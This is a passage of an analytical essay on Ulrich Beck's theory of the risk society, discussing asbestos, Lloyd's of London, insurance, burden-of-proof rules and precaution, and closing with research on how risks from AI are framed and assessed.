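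The test is harder to apply to disasters that are rare or that people prevent. If a forecast of ozone loss persuades governments to ban CFCs, the worst of the loss never happens, and the forecast may look mistaken even though scientists were predicting what would happen if production continued. Others can still check the steps behind the prediction, such as whether CFCs reach the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. This fits well with Beck's second thesis, in which he says that people argue about what could happen if they carry on in the same direction. Of the later proposals, Metzner-Szigeth's helps Beck most, although it makes him more of a realist.

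Latour's later objections would undermine the repair. He and Beck argued again in the journal *Common Knowledge* in 2004 and 2005, this time about the Valladolid debate of 1550–51 over whether the Spanish should treat the Indigenous people of the Americas as fellow human beings. Latour retold a story that Indigenous people were meanwhile drowning Spanish prisoners to see whether their bodies would rot. The Spaniards wondered about Indigenous people's souls but not whether they had bodies, while the Indigenous people assumed the Spaniards had souls and were curious about their bodies. Latour thought the two sides disagreed about what the world contains, and he accused Beck of assuming that everyone shares one world and merely views it differently. Anyone who says that hazards are real and risks are defined makes the same assumption.

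Kawabata (川端), in *リスク認識論における実在主義とは何か* ("What is realism in the theory of risk perception?"), treats the Indigenous people in this dispute as a metaphor for a risk, which the people judging it cannot fully know. Kawabata argues that if every perception of risk is a construction, reality is no longer the opposite of construction. There are only many constructions in many places, and Beck and Latour both look for reality among them. On this reading, the dispute has changed what "realism" means.

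The threat CFCs posed to the ozone layer in 1960 is hard to fit into this account, because nobody had yet constructed that risk. A follower of Latour could say that the research of 1974 made it true, from then on, that CFCs had been a threat all along, but this makes the past depend on later laboratory work. It is easier to believe that the CFCs were already there and that chemists later discovered their effects.

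Jong finds a different contradiction in Beck, who describes a fluid social world that sociologists must study case by case, but tells them in advance to use "cosmopolitan" categories, which cross national borders. Jong argues that sociologists have to find out whether people respond to a danger across borders or within them. Covid-19 spread around the world, yet each society responded in its own way, and its response changed over time.

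Jong's remedy comes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who studied how people with unequal money, education and connections compete in particular areas of social life. It helps with Levitas's complaint because it puts unequal resources back into the explanation of how people perceive and handle risks, but it doesn't settle whether risks are real. Jong still accepts Beck's claim that risk itself is neutral between classes, though Culver's comparison of Bavaria with Bangladesh suggests that this is a mistake.

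### Risk as staged anticipation

In his later work, Beck describes risk as a catastrophe that people anticipate and *stage* in the present. The geographer Heike Egner explains in the essays by Culver and colleagues that people have to picture a future catastrophe before they can take measures against it, so staging does not mean deliberate fraud. In his 2006 lecture, Beck says that without images, symbols and mass media, risks "are nothing at all". In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009), he calls risk both "existent and non-existent", because the anticipation exists now and the catastrophe does not.

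This improves on the first thesis because it gives different names to the feared event and people's anticipation of it. But Beck says in the same lecture that the more firmly people deny the world risk society, the more easily it can become a reality. If risk is only anticipation, successful denial should reduce it. He must mean that denial makes the catastrophe more likely, which is a claim about hazards.

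Beck also needs a word for a process that is under way but that nobody has noticed, because neither "risk" nor "catastrophe" covers it. Between the invention of CFC coolants and 1974, for example, the gases were accumulating, but nobody anticipated a catastrophe and none had yet occurred.

Beck has difficulty saying what is new about the risk society if he defines it only by how people stage the anticipation of disaster. Culver pointed to the Cold War, when governments tested nuclear weapons in public and schoolchildren practised hiding under their desks. By that definition, Cold War society was already a risk society, and its threat was more urgent than the terrorism that Beck discussed after 2001. Beck could reply that nuclear war would have been deliberate, whereas ozone loss is a side effect of ordinary industry. That distinction is sensible, but it concerns where the hazards come from,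 not how people stage them.

Egner asked Beck whether people live in a risky world mainly because he had "invented" the risk society. After a long pause, she reports, he agreed in part. She adds that people can talk more about risk even when the real risks haven't increased, and that risk researchers benefit from this talk because it helps them get funding.

Beck's own example of the Iraq War shows why the difference matters. He says the United States and its allies fought it at least partly to keep terrorists from obtaining weapons of mass destruction, although nobody could know whether they would. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. By Beck's later definition, the risk was as genuine as that of climate change, because governments staged it and acted on it. Beck did recognize that assuming there was no danger would also have meant acting without knowledge. But anyone who thinks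 the climate forecasts deserved more trust than the forecasts about Iraq has to compare the evidence about carbon dioxide with the evidence about the weapons.

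## Who decides what counts as a technological risk

Governments, courts and companies follow rules when they weigh evidence about dangers, and different rules can lead them to opposite answers. Beck counts these rules among the "relations of definition", a phrase he modelled on Karl Marx's "relations of production". Marx thought that owning the factories gave capitalists power over workers, and Beck thinks that controlling how risks are defined gives people a similar power.

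In *Ulrich Beck*, Gabe Mythen quotes Beck's list of what these relations determine: "data, knowledge, proofs, culprits and compensation". Beck turns the list into questions in *World at Risk*, an article from 2008. He asks who determines whether a product is dangerous, and whether responsibility lies with the people who make it, profit from it or suffer from it. He also asks who decides when a cause counts as established, who can demand information from whom, what counts as proof when all the available knowledge is disputed, and who decides on compensation.

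### The burden of proof

Suppose a study finds that workers who handle a solvent get a certain cancer 20 per cent more often than other people. The study is small, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from 5 per cent less often to 50 per cent more often. Whether the solvent officially counts as a risk depends on who has the burden of proof and what they must prove.

| Rule | Official answer |
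|---|---|
| A regulator may ban the solvent only if it can show that the solvent causes cancer | Legal, because the study can't rule out that it has no effect |
| The maker may sell the solvent only if it can show that any increase is below 10 per cent | Illegal, because the study can't rule out a larger increase |
| A worker gets compensation only if the solvent more probably than not caused that worker's own cancer | Nobody gets compensation |

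The last answer holds even if the figure of 20 per cent is exactly right. Of every 120 cancers among the workers, 100 would have happened anyway and the solvent caused 20. The chance that it caused any one patient's cancer is therefore one in six, and a court that requires more than an even chance will reject all 120 claims.

The solvent is equally poisonous under all three rules. But fewer people would breathe it under a ban, so even a strict realist has reason to care about relations of definition.

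The solvent's maker may be responsible for the workers' illness, but so may the employer who bought no ventilation and the inspector who never came. Lau (1992), in *Social Conflicts about the Definition of Risks*, argues that people often have to decide on practical grounds where a causal explanation should begin or stop. Their decision can determine whether one big company pays or many small ones do. Lau adds that the definition of a risk also determines which scientists count as competent, which gives scientists an interest in how others define it.

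The more powerful side in a dispute over risk can still be right, and winning the public argument doesn't change the physical facts. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace estimated that the buoy held about 5,000 tonnes of oil. It won the public argument, and Shell dropped the plan after protests and boycotts. As Mythen recounts, an independent investigation then found 75 to 100 tonnes, much closer to Shell's estimate of about 50, and Greenpeace apologised.

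### Asbestos and Lloyd's of London

Asbestos, Beck's example of a risk that manufacturers denied, is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Breathing its fibres can scar the lungs and cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lung lining that usually takes thirty years or more to appear. In 1930 two British factory inspectors, Edward Merewether and Charles Price, reported that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they examined had scarred lungs. The government introduced dust controls for asbestos factories the next year, but these did little to protect people who installed the material elsewhere. The wartime boom in asbestos that Beck describes came a decade after the report.

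In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving men at one British asbestos factory had about ten times the normal rate of lung cancer. Five years later, researchers in South Africa linked mesothelioma to asbestos, including in people who had only lived near the mines. Beck thinks commercial success and the absence of lawsuits made manufacturers complacent, and he compares them to tobacco companies. The economist John Kay is more exact in *Insurance* (2001), writing that people had long known asbestos was harmful but hadn't known how harmful.

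In 1973 an American appeals court upheld a verdict against asbestos manufacturers who had failed to warn an insulation worker, Clarence Borel. Thousands of other workers then sued. The manufacturers turned to their insurers, many of them at Lloyd's of London, where wealthy individuals called *Names* backed policies with everything they owned. Some of the policies dated from the 1940s and covered any liability they didn't expressly exclude.

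Courts then had to decide when asbestos had injured someone who, for example, inhaled it in 1950 and fell ill in 1980. In 1980, one American appeals court ruled that the injury occurred during the years when the worker breathed the fibres, so the insurers from those years had to pay. In 1981, another ruled that a manufacturer could claim from any insurer that had covered it between the first exposure and the illness. In 1982, a third ruled that the injury occurred when the disease began, so later insurers had to pay. The courts largely agreed about what asbestos does to lungs but disagreed about what "injury" meant in an insurance policy.

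Lloyd's members, known as Names, joined for a year at a time. Each year's members normally closed their accounts by paying the next year's members to take over any remaining liabilities, so someone who joined in 1985 could inherit liabilities from 1940s policies. According to the blog post *ultimate risk adam raphael* (2011), membership rose from 18,552 in 1980 to a peak of 32,433 in 1988. Some Names alleged that Lloyd's had recruited them to spread the losses it expected across more people, but the courts rejected this.

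Time's *Lloyd's Of London Falling Down* reports that Lloyd's acknowledged the extent of the asbestos calamity in 1991, when it announced a loss of $980 million. The next year it reported a loss of $3.85 billion. Lloyd's own history, *New frontiers and greater risk*, puts the total loss at £8 billion over five years and says it nearly caused the market to collapse.

Besides asbestos, the same history blames pollution claims and a series of huge oil, wind and fire disasters for the near collapse. But *An essay on liability insurance and accident compensation* attributes it mainly to losses on American liability insurance, which includes asbestos claims, so the case broadly supports Beck's account of a neglected hazard that turned into an economic disaster.

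Even after the claims began, nobody knew how much they would cost. *'Not crippling'*, in Liability Risk and Insurance, reports that one consulting firm expected insurers to pay $120 billion, 60 per cent of a final cost of $200 billion, while a rating agency expected them to pay $65 billion. Some victims risked getting nothing. When the British insurer Chester Street collapsed in 2001, Insurance Times warned that the state-backed safety net covered only losses after 1972, although many of the injuries were older.

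### Are insurers on the victims' side?

Beck concludes from the case of Lloyd's that insurers are natural allies of potential victims. He says an insurer has to pay when the resulting disease appears, even if it seems at first to gain when people overlook a risk. It should therefore listen to early warnings, and even rumours, to protect its business. This is why he contrasts insurers with the engineers who call a chemical plant safe. He saw a similar dispute over genetically modified food.

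An insurer who wrongly judges a plant safe loses money, while an engineer who makes the same mistake may lose nothing. An insurer's refusal to cover a plant is therefore a good reason to question an engineer's assurance that it is safe.

However, the alliance tends to end once the insurer has sold the policy, because after that every successful victim costs it money. Insurers facing asbestos and pollution claims went to court to limit what their policies covered. Beck says underwriters should listen to early warnings, but those at Lloyd's did not. According to Insurance Day's *Modelling liability risk on a named peril basis*, liability insurers have been asking since the early 2000s what "the next asbestos" will be, so that they can avoid it. An insurer that quietly stops covering a chemical protects itself, but it may leave future victims with nobody able to pay them.

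An insurer's refusal to cover a hazard is also weak evidence that the hazard is large. Suppose an accident at a plant would cost £100 million. If the insurer knows that the chance of an accident is one in a thousand each year, its expected annual loss is £100,000, and it can charge slightly more than that. If it knows only that the chance is between one in 100,000 and one in 100, its expected loss could be anywhere from £1,000 to £1 million. A cautious insurer will ask for about £1 million, and an owner who trusts a lower estimate from engineers won't pay that much. The plant then goes without cover even if the engineers are right. Insurers know that drivers will kill thousands of people, but they readily cover cars because they can predict roughly how many.

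The law also affects whether a risk can be insured. A court can make a factory much harder to insure by widening its owner's liability, even if nothing in the factory changes. A legal limit on liability makes it easier to insure. Beck claimed early on that nuclear plants are uninsurable, but private insurers in the United States have covered them since the 1950s. These insurers cover only the first part of the loss, however, and a 1957 law limits total liability, so Beck was right that private insurance doesn't cover the worst case.

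Kunreuther and Pauly explain in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* that American insurers ignored losses from terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001. After insurers and reinsurers had paid most of the $40 billion in insured losses, they were reluctant to offer cover except at very high prices. The danger already existed on 10 September, when the hijackers were in the country, but insurers changed their minds about it after the attacks, much as consumers did about beef in 1996.

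Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, studied what happened next and concluded that the evidence challenged many of Beck's claims about insurability. Insurers compensated the losses reasonably well, and with the government's help they kept selling terrorism cover in many places. But their decisions about uncertainty also created shortages of insurance and shut some people out. In *Uncertain Business*, a book that also covers earthquakes, disability and early death, Ericson and Doyle found that insurers often lacked good scientific data or ignored what they had.

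Politics can also change which risks are insurable. *Solidarity, Markets, and the Regulation of Flood Risks* compares private flood insurance in Germany and England since the 1990s and argues, against Beck, that insurability depends on institutions and on dealings between insurers and the state. An insurer that refuses cover may therefore be worried about the hazard, the lack of data or the courts.

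### Acting before anyone knows

Waiting for proof is especially harmful when a disease takes years to appear. If 1,000 people a year start working with a fibre that makes people ill after thirty years, a government that waits for the first patients will have let 30,000 people start working with it. Beck sees this danger in demanding certainty before anyone acts.

The opposite policy is to act on every possibility. In *World at Risk*, Beck quotes the French scholar François Ewald, who describes precaution as an exercise in doubt, in which one should imagine before acting that a malicious demon has hidden a terrible consequence in an apparently innocent enterprise. But the precaution could also have a terrible hidden consequence. Asbestos protected ships and theatres from fire, so someone imagining the worst in 1900 had reason to fear both installing it and leaving it out. Beck thinks politicians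 tend to overreact because they suffer more for failing to act than for doing too much.

Beck overstates the dilemma, because people can often act sensibly on a rough probability, which is less than certainty but more than a bare possibility. Suppose a ban costs £10 million and would prevent £1 billion of harm if the danger is real. Judged by expected cost, the ban is worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above 1 per cent. A government that puts the chance between 5 and 50 per cent is very uncertain, but it knows enough to impose the ban. If it puts the chance between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, it knows enough to allow the product.

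Beck's dilemma remains when the estimates fall on both sides of 1 per cent, or when nobody can defend any estimate. The government then has to choose which mistake it would rather make, and it does so by deciding who bears the burden of proof. Asbestos dust in factories no longer posed this dilemma by 1930, since a quarter of the workers examined were already ill. Asbestos is therefore a better example of people failing to act on what they know than of the uncertainty that Beck thinks more knowledge may not remove.

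### One person's risk, another's danger

People also disagree about which mistake is worse because some of them make the decision and others live with the consequences. In Luhmann's terms, the people deciding take a risk and the others face a danger. In Lau's example, if a nuclear plant has an accident, its owner could lose an investment, but the people living nearby could lose far more.

Asbestos manufacturers took a risk, while a woman who inhaled fibres while washing her husband's overalls faced a danger. Her husband is harder to classify, because he chose the job but perhaps nobody told him about the fibres. The Lloyd's Names are also hard to classify, because they had agreed to unlimited liability but other people had written the policies that ruined them, in some cases decades earlier.

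Luhmann's distinction concerns how people attribute a loss, which makes it more constructivist than Beck's theory. In *Kanonisierung der Risikosoziologie als Sozialtechnik im Zeitalter der Kakistokratie*, a paper on how the sociology of risk acquired its standard works, van Loon (2024) explains that Luhmann treats risks as categories of communication rather than objective facts. The economy, politics and the law each identify risks by their own criteria.

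In *World at Risk*, Beck distinguishes risks from dangers differently, by whether humans or nature caused them. The Chernobyl fallout was thus a danger to Bavarians in Luhmann's sense but a risk in Beck's. Luhmann's usage explains their anger better, because they had no say over the reactor. Beck similarly says that decision-makers can export hazards to poorer countries or to people not yet born.

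The distinction helps to explain why manufacturers usually want others to prove harm, while their neighbours want the manufacturers to prove safety. It doesn't show which rule is better. If everyone who faced a danger had a veto, nobody could build a hospital or a railway. But there is a good case for making manufacturers prove safety when they keep the profits and the people exposed haven't agreed to the danger and have no prospect of compensation.

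### Risk claims about AI

Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) bring similar questions to artificial intelligence in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*. They take from Beck the idea that risk frameworks make a technology's problems "tolerable" and help to legitimise it. They interviewed a regulator, a security expert and three employees of a medical-device company. The security expert described a braking system with about twenty sensors that all used machine learning, although the engineers who signed off its safety believed the vehicle contained no machine learning.

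In the lecture *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos examines how competing groups came to present AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Galanos points out that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk popularised such warnings with little or no knowledge of AI programming.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They searched for papers in September 2024, so their review does not cover evidence from later systems. They also excluded work that was not peer-reviewed, although they cite an earlier finding that such work dominates the debate.

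Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, hold that risk exists objectively, but that any measurement of it depends on the assessors' knowledge and choices. Separating hazards from their definitions in a similar way would make Beck's position consistent. They also found that 75 per cent of results in studies of hiring software included no estimate of variability.

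How a warning arose does not determine whether it is true. Musk's inexperience doesn't make his warning false, but it is a reason to want better evidence than his word. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given a similar warning, which also needs evidence beyond his expertise. To find out whether people could lose control of an AI system, researchers have to study what such systems can do and how they behave.
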